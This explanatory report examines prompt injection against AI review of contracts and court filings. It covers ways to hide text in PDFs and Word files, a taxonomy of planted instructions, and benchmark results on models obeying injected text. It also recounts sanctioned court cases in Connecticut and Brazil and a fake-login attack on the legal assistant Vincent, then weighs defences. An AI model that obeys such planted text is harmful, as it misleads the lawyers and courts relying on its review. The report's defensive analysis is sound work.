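# Can AI review of legal documents be trusted when a document may contain hidden instructions?

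## How AI reviews legal documents and how planted text reaches it

AI review of legal documents is the use of large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to read contracts and court filings and report on them to a lawyer. The document often comes from the counterparty, the other side in a deal or dispute, who controls every character in the file. The counterparty can therefore add a planted instruction, which is text meant to steer an AI system that reads the document. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) traces it to March 2023, when a researcher named Riedl put white text on his personal web page and got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to return false information about him. Job applicants were planting text in their CVs later that year, and academics later did the same in their papers. Contracts are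 a newer target. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026), a study from the contract-review company Ivo, found few documented real-world examples.

### Three products and one contract

Lawyers mostly ask AI review tools for a redline, a summary or a review report. A redline marks proposed additions and deletions in the document, usually as tracked changes in Microsoft Word. A summary restates the main terms or, when the counterparty has sent back a marked-up draft, lists its changes. A review report assesses the clauses, normally against a playbook, a legal team's list of clauses to look for and positions to take on them. Law Insider's *How AI Contract Review Works* gives the sample position of capping indirect damages at twice the fees unless the counterparty's revenue exceeds $50 million.

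*Use CoCounsel for Microsoft Word for contract review* describes how CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant, presents its review in two tabs. The first lists the playbook's clauses and flags each as missing, acceptable or having issues. The second lists only the issues, sorted into high-risk, major and minor, so a clause that the model rates acceptable does not appear there. The lawyer then accepts or rejects the suggested revisions.

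Suppose a buyer's lawyer has to review a 40-page supply contract written by the supplier. A clause on page 31 caps the supplier's liability at one month's fees, although the cap in the buyer's playbook is twelve months' fees. Directly beneath the clause, in white type on the white page, is an instruction to AI reviewers to treat the cap as standard. The lawyer uploads the contract to an AI tool and asks for an issues report and a redline. The report omits the cap, and the redline leaves the clause unchanged.

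### From upload to output

The tool first extracts the file's text. Scans require optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of words into characters. Spellbook, a contract software vendor, begins its description of the process with OCR. An ordinary PDF or Word file already contains characters that software can copy directly. These stored characters, called the text layer, may differ from what the page shows.

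Some models receive a document as both text and images. For example, when a developer sends a PDF to Claude, Anthropic extracts the text of each page and supplies it with an image of that page. The text of a page typically takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the 40-page supply contract would take about 60,000 to 120,000. Anthropic's *PDF support* gives a limit of 600 pages per request, or 100 for models with smaller context windows, so the whole contract can be sent in one request.

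Other tools first split the document into chunks. *Word* (Chauhan, 2026), Microsoft's announcement of a legal agent inside its word processor, describes a workflow that reviews contracts clause by clause against a playbook. When a document is split, planted text can affect only the requests that contain it. White text right under the liability cap will almost certainly share a chunk with the liability clause, but white text in the notices clause on page 38 might never do so.

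The tool then builds a prompt from the vendor's standing instructions, the lawyer's request, the relevant playbook positions and the contract text. The model produces findings and proposed wording, which conventional software can then insert into the document. According to Chauhan, Microsoft's agent does this with a purpose-built algorithm that preserves formatting, tables and earlier tracked changes. This makes the redline tidier and more predictable, but it does not help with the supply contract, because the algorithm cannot insert an edit the model did not propose.

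These products have moved quickly into ordinary legal work. Microsoft (2026) began previewing its agent in the spring and scheduled the general release for early October.

### One stream of tokens

The model processes the lawyer's request and the supplier's contract as a single sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with databases, where attackers also used to disguise commands as data. Database engineers fixed the problem with parameterised queries, which prevent the engine from interpreting a user's input as a command. A language model has no such mechanism, since it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C thinks its weakness to planted instructions may never go away entirely.

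Developers use tags to label each stretch of text a model reads as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models use those labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity alone, which tag was in force. When they ran the classifier on text whose style and tag disagreed, its results matched the style. Text that sounded like a user's request registered inside the model as one, even when it was tagged as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest.

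Training can also make models more resistant to planted instructions. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes how the company teaches its models to give system messages the highest priority, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. In the training examples, a higher-ranking message contains a simple rule, such as answering only yes or no, and a lower-ranking message is written to make the model break it. A script checks whether the reply follows the rule. After this training, a small GPT-5 model's score rose from 0.86 to 0.94 on a public test of conflicts between system and user messages, but stayed at 0.86 on an internal test of conflicts between system and developer messages. The model also became better at resisting malicious instructions in tool output.

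The training changes how often a model obeys the wrong source, but the amount varies widely between models. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations in scenarios where content from a tool included an instruction that conflicted with the user's task. On average, the models kept to the user's task 69.6 percent of the time, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 100 percent and Qwen 3 235B at 5.4 percent. A perfect score is impressive, but the test builds its scenarios from fixed templates, and Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human attackers routinely beat models with near-perfect benchmark results.

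The averages also obscure a large difference between types of planted instruction. The models declined 94 percent of the time when the instruction was to close other customers' support tickets, but only 45.4 percent of the time when it was to misrepresent information a tool had returned. The second figure matters more for lawyers, because contract review consists almost entirely of reporting information and involves very little action.

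Ranking by source also depends on where the review tool puts the contract. If the contract's text goes into the same message as the lawyer's request, it gets the same rank as the request. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) tested moving untrusted text to the lowest-ranked channel, tool results. Models graded answers placed either in the user's message or in a simulated tool result, while an automated attacker searched for text that would win an undeserved good mark. Using the tool result made the attacks more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons and less successful in one, with no clear difference in the other 30. On one task, marking maths answers right or wrong, a written warning worked much better, cutting the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 43 percent to 2 percent. When the warning was combined with the tool result,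 the rate was 63 percent.

Many of the winning texts claimed that somebody had already checked the answer. Gros and Gleave suspect that models give such claims extra weight in tool results because tools are often the source of truth in training. Ranking instructions by priority also doesn't address these claims, because a ranking only settles conflicts between instructions. A sentence stating that both sides' lawyers have approved the liability terms looks like information about the contract, which the model is meant to read, rather than an instruction.

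### Where the page and the text layer come apart

Hidden text is text that software can read but a person looking at the page cannot. Schlegel warns in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* that the court's system may read a different document from the one the judge reads.

The most common way to hide text in a PDF is to make it the same colour as the background. Text can also be too small to see, fully transparent, underneath a picture, outside the visible area of the page, or in a layer that the file's author has switched off. Murray lists all of these methods, along with fonts that display one character while the file stores another. Text can also be hidden in a scan, because OCR software makes scans searchable by placing a text layer behind the picture of the page. Schlegel points out that the judge looks at the picture while the computer reads the text layer.

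A PDF can also hold text in places most readers never look. *Prompt Injection em Documentos Judiciais* (Alcântara, 2026), a survey by a Brazilian lawyer, lists the metadata (title, subject, keywords), invisible form fields, image descriptions meant for screen readers, and the field in a digital signature that gives the reason for signing. Some AI systems pass metadata to the model before the document itself. Someone can also add content to a PDF after it is signed, and the signature on the original part will still verify.

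Whether text hidden in a given place reaches the AI depends on the extraction software. According to Alcântara, extractors for AI systems commonly read switched-off layers. Murray found that two widely used extractors, PyMuPDF and pdftotext, skip these layers, while ChatGPT's own file reader does not. Pdftotext also misses text outside the page boundaries, but ChatGPT picks it up. A lawyer who extracts the text with one program and finds nothing odd may therefore miss text that the AI reads.

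Word files may be even easier to hide text in, because negotiation fills them with material outside the body text. Word also has a formatting option that hides text. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word*, a help page from April 2026, when the add-in was in beta, listed what the model receives: text, comments, tracked changes, footnotes, tables and bookmarks. The page said the tool could summarise a counterparty's redlines, but also warned users not to open counterparty files with it because they might contain hidden instructions. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reported that Microsoft's Copilot for Word discarded colour and font size before processing, so the model received tiny white type as ordinary text. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, Microsoft's first fix,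 in April, blocked the researcher's original instructions but not a reworded version, and a second fix followed on July 14.

Some mismatches have innocent causes. Heimann and colleagues checked 120 contracts from each of two collections and found that PDF extraction had left stray spaces inside words in 90 percent of one sample and all of the other. Microscopic type also appears in watermarks and system footers. To distinguish accidental from deliberate hiding, Alcântara advises looking at the hiding method, the content, and whether the same pattern recurs across documents from the same source. An instruction addressed to an AI system is unlikely to be a formatting error.

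### The kinds of planted text

Whoever plants the text chooses both where to put it and what kind to use. The first six kinds in this table follow Heimann and colleagues' classification for a benchmark of contract attacks. They set aside the last kind in the table as a matter of checking facts.

| Kind | What it does | Can it stand in plain view? |
|---|---|---|
| Open command | Orders the AI system to drop its task and give a fixed answer | In theory, but any human reader would notice |
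| Forged system message | Imitates the tool's own software, for example an earlier stage that has settled the question | In theory, but it looks out of place in a contract |
| Drafting note | Poses as a leftover note between lawyers and includes a direction to automated tools | Yes, it resembles an editing slip |
| Instruction written as a contract clause | Has the parties "agree" what any AI reviewer shall record or leave out | Yes |
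| Citation limit | Names one passage as the only source a review may cite on a topic | Yes |
| Scope claim | States that a matter is already settled or excluded from review, with no instruction to the reader | Yes |
| Slanted description | Presents a term or a party favourably, in words that read as fact | Yes |

Only the text in the top two rows needs to be hidden. The rest can appear in ordinary black type, where a tired human reader may take it for boilerplate. Heimann and colleagues point out that a planted drafting note is easy to deny, since genuine leftover notes look the same. They regard the scope claim as the form a sophisticated counterparty would choose. A scope claim can also be true, since parties do sign side letters and lawyers do settle clauses before the final draft is circulated, so its presence doesn't prove a motive.

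Contract text addressed to software is not suspicious in itself either. One of the harmless control texts in the same benchmark is a request that any AI reviewer include the agreement's effective date in its summary, which a lawyer might find helpful.

Slanted description is the hardest kind of planted text to define. Alcântara's example is a PDF whose subject field contains claims that the bank performed its obligations and the consumer acted in bad faith, but no instructions. In the body of a brief, the same claims would be advocacy, which a court expects. In the subject field they are planted text, because the software reads them under a label that suggests neutral facts about the file, and the human reader never sees them.

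### What planted text does to a review

Planted text that succeeds can put a false statement in the review, such as a claim that the supply contract has no liability cap. It can also make the review leave out the cap, or describe the cap accurately but call it acceptable. A false statement is the easiest of these to catch, because the lawyer can check it against the clause. An omission gives the lawyer no statement to check. When the review softens its judgment but gets the facts right, the lawyer can detect the problem only by comparing the judgment with the playbook or their own sense of the market.

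One effect can turn into another when a tool presents its results. The white text in the supply contract is meant only to soften the tool's judgment of the cap, so that it calls the cap standard. In a product laid out like CoCounsel, the tab listing every clause would show the cap as acceptable, but the tab listing issues would leave it out. For a lawyer working from the issues tab, the milder judgment has become an omission. The redline would also leave the clause unchanged, because the tool had judged the cap acceptable.

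Research covers false reporting, omission and milder judgment unevenly. McCauley and colleagues score the first two separately, but they test pressure on a model's evaluations only when it comes from the user rather than from planted instructions. Gros and Gleave's grading experiments come closer to testing for milder judgment, although their models graded answers to questions rather than reviewing contracts.

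AI review can also go wrong when no one has planted any text. Microsoft's *Legal Agent*, the product's transparency documentation, warns that in long or complex documents the agent may miss relevant clauses or misapply the playbook, and that its citations may be inaccurate. If a report omits the liability cap, a reader can't tell from the report alone whether the model missed the clause or white text in the document caused the omission.

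Running the same request on the same file, with and without the planted text, can help distinguish an error the text caused from an ordinary one. McCauley and colleagues ran a version of this comparison across their whole benchmark. On comparable tasks, the models passed 98.3 percent of the time with clean tool content and 69.6 percent with a planted instruction present, so ordinary failure accounts for little of the gap. An ordinary error may also drop a clause that favours the buyer as easily as one that favours the supplier, whereas the white text under the cap was put there by someone who gains if the buyer's lawyer never reads page 31.

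## Known cases in court filings and legal software

The 40-page supply contract is hypothetical, but people have planted instructions in real legal documents. Most known cases come from courts, where filings are public and judges explain their decisions in writing. A litigant in Connecticut planted instructions in filings to a court that did not use AI to review them. Two lawyers in Brazil tried the same thing in a court that did use AI. The security firm PromptArmor also showed that a planted passage could make Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers, display a false login page.

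### A Connecticut motion with white text

According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in October 2025, alleging privacy violations, discrimination and other wrongs. He asked the Connecticut Superior Court for a default, a ruling against a party that has failed to take a required step, but the chief clerk refused. On July 24, 2026, he filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default". Brendan Palfreyman, the lawyer who publicised the case, writes in Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) that the motion contained tiny white text under the caption and again at the end. The text instructed any AI model reading the document to agree with the filing and to treat the clerk's refusal as an error to be corrected. A second filing that day contained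 a shorter version.

These were open commands, the crudest kind of planted text. The two filings had more white space than Elliott's others, so someone looked closely at the gaps and found the commands.

Accounts differ on who identified the hidden text. Palfreyman credits the judge, Walter M. Spader Jr., who was working through the docket on paper, and so do Bush and Gray (2026) in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. 404 Media credits someone working for the court. In the order that 404 Media quotes, Spader wrote that "the Court" had identified the text, which could mean the judge or the staff. Accounts also differ on the type size, which 404 Media gives as 3-point and Lee and Wood (2026) give as 4-point in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* reproduces Spader's formal finding,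 which gives the size only as "tiny-point type".

Either way, a person found the text, helped by the gap it left on the page. White type takes up as much room as black type of the same size. If Elliott had hidden the text in the file's metadata or a switched-off layer, there would have been no gap to notice.

On July 31 Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself at a hearing on August 4 and warned him about concealed text. That afternoon Elliott emailed the defendant's lawyers about the hearing, so he knew of the order. He then hid a line of nonsense in another filing. On the morning of the hearing he hid a greeting in one document and a link to a Nosferatu video in another. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that these later messages were not instructions to an AI system.

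At the hearing, Elliott described himself as a dutiful citizen auditing the court's AI. Some of the court's earlier orders had consisted of only the word "DENIED", and he said he wanted to know whether anybody was reading his pleadings. He attributed the second instruction to a copying mistake and said the later messages were jokes. Spader did not find the audit story credible.

Elliott later gave 404 Media a more careful defence. He argued that if the court used no AI, nobody would ever discover the instruction, and if it did use AI, the system would encounter the text and so confirm that it had processed the document. The first claim turned out to be false, since the court used no AI on the filing and somebody discovered the text anyway. The second is weak because an AI system that obeyed would have produced an analysis favouring Elliott, which would look much like the work of a clerk who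 agreed with him. A real audit would ask for something harmless and recognisable, such as the trap word a professor hid in an exam to catch students using AI. Spader himself cited that example, according to *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* (Kumar and Kumar, 2026).

404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott and, when the reporters asked whether the filing contained a planted instruction, replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This is mildly reassuring, but it was one test of one product. The motion was also weak, since Spader had already denied it on the merits, so a model might have rejected it even if the hidden text had shifted its analysis somewhat towards Elliott. The reporters don't describe repeating the test without the white text.

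### Why Spader punished an attempt that failed

Spader could find no decision from Connecticut or elsewhere in the United States that directly addressed the conduct. Connecticut had adopted a rule on generative AI only weeks earlier, but it requires filers to verify an AI tool's output, and Elliott had tampered with the input. Spader acknowledged that the rule's drafters had hardly imagined such conduct, in passages that Berman quotes at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*. He relied instead on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings, the duty of candour, and the good-faith certification that every filer makes.

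Spader reasoned that a filing goes to both the court and the other party, and both assume that what they see is what the filer wrote. Hidden text breaks that assumption. He compared it to an *ex parte* communication, in which one side speaks to the judge without the other present, because the other side cannot answer an argument it never sees. He also asked readers to consider a party who arranged for an automated agent to send covert messages to a juror during a trial.

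On this view, the concealment matters more than the content. Elliott was free to write openly about the court's possible use of AI, and the defendant could then have read and answered it. Spader treated the decision to hide the instruction as evidence of a malicious purpose. That reasoning works well for white text in a motion, but less well for planted text in plain view, such as a scope claim in ordinary black type, because the other side can see it and may not realise what it is for. The comparison is weaker still for contracts, since a negotiation has no judge to approach in private.

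The hidden text had no effect, which made any sanction harder to justify. The Connecticut Judicial Branch does not use AI to review filings, and Spader had decided the motion from a printed copy. He still held that "the wrong lies in the attempt" and wrote that a concealed falsehood remains improper even if its intended victim never reads it.

Under Spader's approach, the file itself is enough to prove the wrong, so a court can avoid the difficult question of whether the hidden text had an effect. If an effect were required, the defendant would have to show that a model had read the text and changed its answer because of it, which is seldom clear from an AI summary alone.

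It also widens the class of victims, because Elliott's instruction addressed whatever tool any reader might use, and the readers included the defendant's lawyers. Like the buyer's lawyer with the supply contract, they had a document from the other side and might well have wanted a quick summary of it. Spader warned the bar that an opponent's document production, a witness statement or an expert report could also carry planted instructions.

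Courts had already punished lawyers over AI, but for fabricated citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2026, the Connecticut Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer for fabricated citations in *Tov Realty v. Suarez*. Spader thought the lawyers in those cases had been careless, whereas Elliott had acted intentionally. He added that the first filing might have earned a "no harm, no foul" response if Elliott had stopped there, but that repeating the conduct after a warning called for a firmer one.

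The sanction, imposed on August 6, was still mild. Elliott lost the right to file electronically and must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper. He paid no fine, and his case continues. Spader called the restriction the narrowest measure that would reliably deal with the conduct.

Alston & Bird describe planted instructions as an inherently digital tactic that paper filing will prevent. Elliott disagreed, telling 404 Media that pale grey text on paper could survive when a clerk scans the page. He has a point, because OCR software may pick up faint print that a tired reader misses, although white text leaves no mark on a printout. Paper filing also doesn't prevent instructions planted in plain view.

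Not every institution can fall back on paper. Bush and Gray note that the US Patent and Trademark Office charges $400 for paper filing and adds a surcharge when an application's main text is not in Word's DOCX format. The office's examiners then search that text with AI. Competitors can also add documents to an applicant's file by submitting earlier publications for the examiner to consider, so an applicant does not control everything the software reads.

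Spader welcomed the use of AI by people who cannot afford a lawyer. He used AI features in Westlaw, a legal research service, to check his authorities, and Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian judgment that he cited as an illustration. The court therefore avoided AI only in handling the parties' filings.

### Brazil, where the court did use AI

On May 12, 2026, the Third Labour Court of Parauapebas issued the judgment that Spader put through Gemini. Two lawyers had hidden white text in a petition. According to Lee and Wood, the text was an instruction for the AI system to treat the filing lightly and not to challenge the attached documents.

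Lee and Wood describe the target as the tribunal's own AI. But challenging a party's documents is normally the opponent's job, so an instruction not to challenge them would make at least as much sense if it were aimed at a tool the opposing lawyers were using to draft a reply. According to Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, the lawyers knew that the courts "and possibly opposing counsel" used AI to review filings.

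Brazilian labour courts run an AI system called Galileu. According to Lee and Wood, Galileu flagged the passage and blocked it before the model processed the text. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, Alston & Bird, and Kumar and Kumar also credit the court's software rather than the judge. These accounts corroborate each other less than they appear to, because Alston & Bird and Kumar and Kumar were summarising Spader's decision, and Spader had read the judgment in a machine translation.

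The court fined the lawyers 10 percent of the amount in dispute, roughly R$84,000 (about US$16,000), and referred them to the bar. The penalty was far heavier than Elliott's, but these were licensed lawyers filing in a court that did use AI on its documents.

If Galileu did catch the text, its screening succeeded, but the text was easy to detect. It was an order to an AI system in white type on a white page, so both its format and its content were suspicious. Catching it would be only weak evidence of how Galileu would handle a sentence in black type stating that the parties have already agreed a point.

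More Brazilian cases followed within months. In June a state judge in Sousa, Paraíba, fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 over hidden commands in a petition, as reported in PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026).

In September the technique reached Brazil's highest court, the Supreme Federal Court. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, calls it the court's first detected case. The court's technology office alerted the chambers of Justice Cristiano Zanin to hidden text in an appeal filed for a Black civil servant after the Minas Gerais courts annulled her appointment under a racial quota. Macia's newspaper, Gazeta do Povo, confirmed that one of the filings contained two identical hidden passages under a heading about strong arguments for granting the appeal. In more than 400 words, the lawyer argued his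 client's side and suggested an outcome.

Much of that text was advocacy, and most of it could presumably have gone in the visible brief. It was wrong to put it where only software would read it. The lawyer admitted what he had done, said that his client had known nothing of it, and said that he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not considered his point. Zanin and a second justice, Alexandre de Moraes, voted to fine him two months' minimum wage, or R$3,242. Zanin also notified the bar and federal prosecutors. Like Spader, he was ready to punish a hidden instruction even though he said that he does not use AI to analyze cases.

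A few days later, Moraes acted in a second case. *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reports that he imposed a R$5,000 fine on a lawyer defending a client accused over the attempted coup of January 8, 2023. *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (RedeTV!, 2026) describes the planted text as an instruction, in small letters at the top of the petition, for the AI system to refuse all GPT commands. If it had worked, it would probably have stopped the tool from functioning rather than biased its analysis.

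This lawyer says he did not know the text was there, and he has appealed. His denial is hard to assess from outside because petitions pass through templates, assistants and colleagues, and hidden text does not show who typed it. Elliott and the lawyer in Zanin's case both admitted planting theirs, so the judges did not have to determine who was responsible.

RedeTV! also describes a petition in a murder case at the Superior Court of Justice that contained an instruction for any AI reader to interpret it in the defence's favour. That case went to federal prosecutors and the Paraíba bar. According to the same report, Brazilian courts had identified 83 cases by early November, in state courts and the two high courts. This figure is a journalistic tally from a survey presented on the television programme *Fantástico*, not an official statistic, and RedeTV! does not state what period it covers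 or how the courts found the cases. Brazil's National Council of Justice has issued recommendations on hidden commands in petitions.

### The false login page in Vincent

Vincent is the AI assistant on vLex, a legal research platform. Lee and Wood report that more than 200,000 firms, bar associations and governments use vLex. In December 2025, PromptArmor hid a passage in a document and disguised it as a quotation from a witness. When a user asked Vincent for the document's direct quotations, its answer included the planted passage. The passage contained a web address, and the chat window displayed the page at that address, a fake vLex login screen, over the conversation. Whatever the user typed into it went to the attacker.

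Vincent's repetition of the planted passage was consistent with the user's request, because the user wanted quotations and the passage looked like one. Training a model to put a user's instructions above a document's might therefore not have helped. The damage came from the software around the model, which rendered the output as web content instead of plain text.

PromptArmor found that more complex attacks could also steal the token that keeps a user logged in, or extract data without the user clicking on anything. This was a demonstration by researchers, not an attack on a working law firm, and vLex fixed the flaw after PromptArmor disclosed it.

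Lee and Wood compare the Connecticut, Parauapebas and Vincent incidents and conclude that the courtroom attempt was by far the least dangerous. In their analysis, the danger depends on whether anything inspects a document before the model reads it, and on what the tool can do with the model's output. In Connecticut, no model read the filings. In Parauapebas, there was a model, but also a working inspection. Vincent read whatever its users gave it, and its output could show them a fake page.

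That is a sensible way to rank security risks, but a lawyer deciding whether to trust a review may want a different ranking. A misleading report requires no special capability, since every review tool produces text that a lawyer relies on. A vendor can permanently remove one weakness by stopping a chat window from displaying outside web pages, but no equivalent fix exists for a model that follows an instruction to treat a liability cap as standard. An alert user may also notice something odd about a fake login page.

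### How common planted text is in legal documents

None of the incidents above involved a commercial contract or the disclosure of documents between parties to a lawsuit. Heimann and colleagues found few contract cases. The evidence of a threat to contract review therefore comes mainly from experiments and from the analogy with court filings.

The analogy is reasonable with respect to motive. People who stood to gain from a favourable reading planted text in documents they controlled, and some of them were lawyers who risked their careers to do so. A supplier drafting a contract has a similar opportunity and a financial reason to use it. The court cases offer almost no evidence about whether planted text works. Elliott's text had no model to influence, software reportedly blocked the text in Parauapebas, and Zanin says he uses no AI in his analysis. No one established that planted text had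 changed a ruling or a lawyer's advice in any of the cases described here.

The Brazilian tally is not enough to calculate a rate either. It includes only the cases that somebody caught, and the share of planted text that gets caught is unknown. If Brazilian courts catch half of it, 83 cases imply 166 documents, but if they catch one in a hundred, the total is 8,300. Even a reliable total would have to be divided by the number of filings the courts inspected to give a rate.

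Crude attempts are also easier to detect. White text leaves gaps on the page, and text addressed openly to an AI system is easy to recognise once someone finds it. Techdirt calls such text "trivially easy to catch once anyone bothers to look", which is fair for Elliott's motion. A scope claim in ordinary type leaves no such gap. A collection of caught cases will therefore overrepresent clumsy commands relative to subtle statements.

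The run of Brazilian cases since May may reflect more hidden instructions, more searching for them, or both. Brazilian tribunals have begun publishing guidance on inspecting documents before an AI system reads them, and courts that start looking will find long-standing practices as well as new ones. If the lawyer who denies knowing about the hidden line in his petition is telling the truth, the count could also include people who were not to blame.

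Hidden instructions in contracts are likely to become public even less often than those in filings. A court can examine a filing, demand an explanation and publish its findings. A buyer's lawyer who discovers white text in a draft usually has a duty of confidentiality and a client who may still want the deal, so the natural response is to delete the text, fix the clause and perhaps complain to the supplier in private. If the lawyer never discovers the text, the only trace is an instruction in a stored file that nobody has reason to reopen unless the parties dispute the liability cap.

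## Four answers to whether the reviews can be trusted

The buyer's lawyer has to decide how far to rely on the report without knowing whether page 31 contains hidden instructions. Judges, court administrators, law firms and software companies have proposed four safeguards. A responsible lawyer can verify the review, software can inspect the document before the model reads it, developers can build models and tools that resist planted text, or the lawyer can ask only narrow questions and check each answer against a clause. Few people rely on just one safeguard. The main disagreement is over which one still works when the others fail.

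### Verification by a responsible lawyer

Court rules on AI mostly hold people responsible for what the software produces. Connecticut's rule, as Chambers quotes it, applies to anyone who uses generative AI to create or edit a court filing. According to Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, people who ignore the rule risk sanctions that could end their case.

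The Connecticut rule covers writing documents, but the buyer's lawyer is reading one. The UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) is closer to the lawyer's situation because it covers judges who use AI to read other people's documents. It warns them about white text but doesn't recommend inspecting the file. Instead, it reminds them that they are personally responsible for anything produced in their name and must always read the underlying documents.

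Judge Spader takes a similar view. In the decision Berman quotes, he wrote that judgment "can never be delegated to a machine in any profession" and that the promise of AI tools depends on a human remaining responsible for the result.

The best argument for verification is that the lawyer can catch a mistake without knowing its cause. The model may have missed the liability cap by accident or because of the white text beneath it, but the lawyer can see the problem either way by reading the clause. Verification also needs no special software, and it still works when someone invents a new way to hide text. Partners already check the work of junior lawyers on the same principle.

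Spader concedes that Connecticut's rule did not cover Elliott's conduct. Even so, the defendant's lawyers could have protected themselves by checking an AI summary of Elliott's motion against the motion itself.

For the supply contract, the answer depends on how the lawyer verifies the report. If they only check its statements against the contract, they won't find a cap that the report omits. If they read all 40 pages, they will find the cap in ordinary black type and the white text won't matter, but then they have reviewed the contract by hand and the AI has saved them little time. The UK Judiciary accepts this extra work for judges, describing generative AI as a potentially useful "secondary tool", but a client who is paying for a quick review may not accept it.

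### Inspection before the model reads

Lee and Wood, of the law firm Jones Walker, advise firms to check documents as they come in, because the file contains the white text itself. Reviewing the output, they write, "cannot tell you whether the model was following your instructions or someone else's". They complain that most AI policies cover the AI's answer but not the document it came from, and they suggest asking vendors what their tools strip from an upload, what they flag, and whether they log the flags.

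Brazil's National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça), which supervises the administration of most of the country's courts, has turned this idea into detailed guidance. Its *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026) begins with the limits of filtering a model's output. A filter can catch things defined in advance, such as a password, or the words "I grant the request" from a tool that is only supposed to summarise. It cannot reliably catch a summary slanted by a hidden instruction, because the summary may still look impartial.

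The council therefore wants safeguards to begin when software extracts the text. The software should record each passage's font size, colour, contrast, position, layer and page. It should then separate the text a reader would ordinarily see from suspicious material such as white type, hidden layers and unusual metadata. The model works mainly from the visible text. The software keeps the suspicious material out of the model's main input, but preserves it, logs why it was removed and lets people review it. Ideally, a separate system does all this before the AI application receives anything.

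Keeping the suspicious text matters because it may be evidence of misconduct. The council also suggests that courts record any detection in the case file, so that the judge and both parties know. It leaves penalties to the judge. A buyer would also want to know that its supplier had planted white text, because that might affect whether it signs the contract.

Other Brazilian courts have adopted a simpler method. The Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026) endorses a protocol, written at a federal regional court, that users paste into the AI system at the start of each session. Under its eleven guidelines, the model should treat all case material as inert data and look for concealed orders, false claims of authority and invisible characters. If it finds a serious sign of tampering, it should withhold its draft until the user confirms. A judge can use the protocol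 without waiting for a vendor. But the model has to read the planted text to inspect it, so the protocol works only if the model doesn't follow the instructions in it, a weakness that inspection by separate software doesn't have.

Supporters of inspection do not claim that it is enough on its own. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça calls human supervision central but insufficient and warns that it can become a formality in courts with heavy caseloads. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* combines verifiable human judgment with checks of the styles, metadata and text layers in opposing filings. Bush and Gray recommend comparing the rendered page with the extracted text but treat a mismatch only as a reason to look closer, since it can come from a legitimate OCR or accessibility layer.

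In the supply contract, a working inspection would detect that the text under the cap matches the page's background. The model would then assess the cap without the supplier's instruction, and the lawyer would find out what the supplier had tried. But if the supplier used a scope claim in black type instead, checks of colour and layer would pass it to the model as ordinary contract text. Lee and Wood discuss only hidden text. The council recognises that planted text can also appear in the body of a petition, and its advanced measures include software that examines the meaning of text.

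### Capable models and well-built tools

When Schlegel raised the problem in 2025, he acknowledged that court tools might already neutralise it and that vendors might strip hidden layers by default. If so, he wrote, "the worry fades". This was a hope, and he said he was no expert in AI security. Software companies have since made firmer claims about products they sell.

Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel to law firms and courts, gives the most direct answer. The company's *When a filing says one thing to the judge* explains that CoCounsel runs imported Word and PDF documents through OCR, which captures only what a human eye can see, so white text and extremely small type would never reach the model. Bush and Gray disagree, writing that white or tiny text remains visible to text extraction or OCR.

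Both accounts could be right about different files. OCR works from a picture of the page, so it can't recognise pure white type on a pure white background. It might recognise off-white or very small type, depending on the contrast and resolution. A tool that reuses a scan's existing text layer instead of running OCR again could also pick up hidden text from that layer. The claim by Thomson Reuters is therefore more convincing for white type than for tiny type. It also covers only documents imported into CoCounsel, and the company doesn't mention its Word add-in, where the lawyer works on a document that is already open.

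Model developers put more weight on the model itself. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu observe that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates a person with a plausible story. They expect a maximally intelligent model to resist such manipulation better than a human would, but add that using one may not always be feasible or affordable.

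They also recommend limiting the damage when a model is fooled. A company that lets support staff issue refunds expects some customers to lie, so it caps the refunds. Similarly, when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party, the software either blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it.

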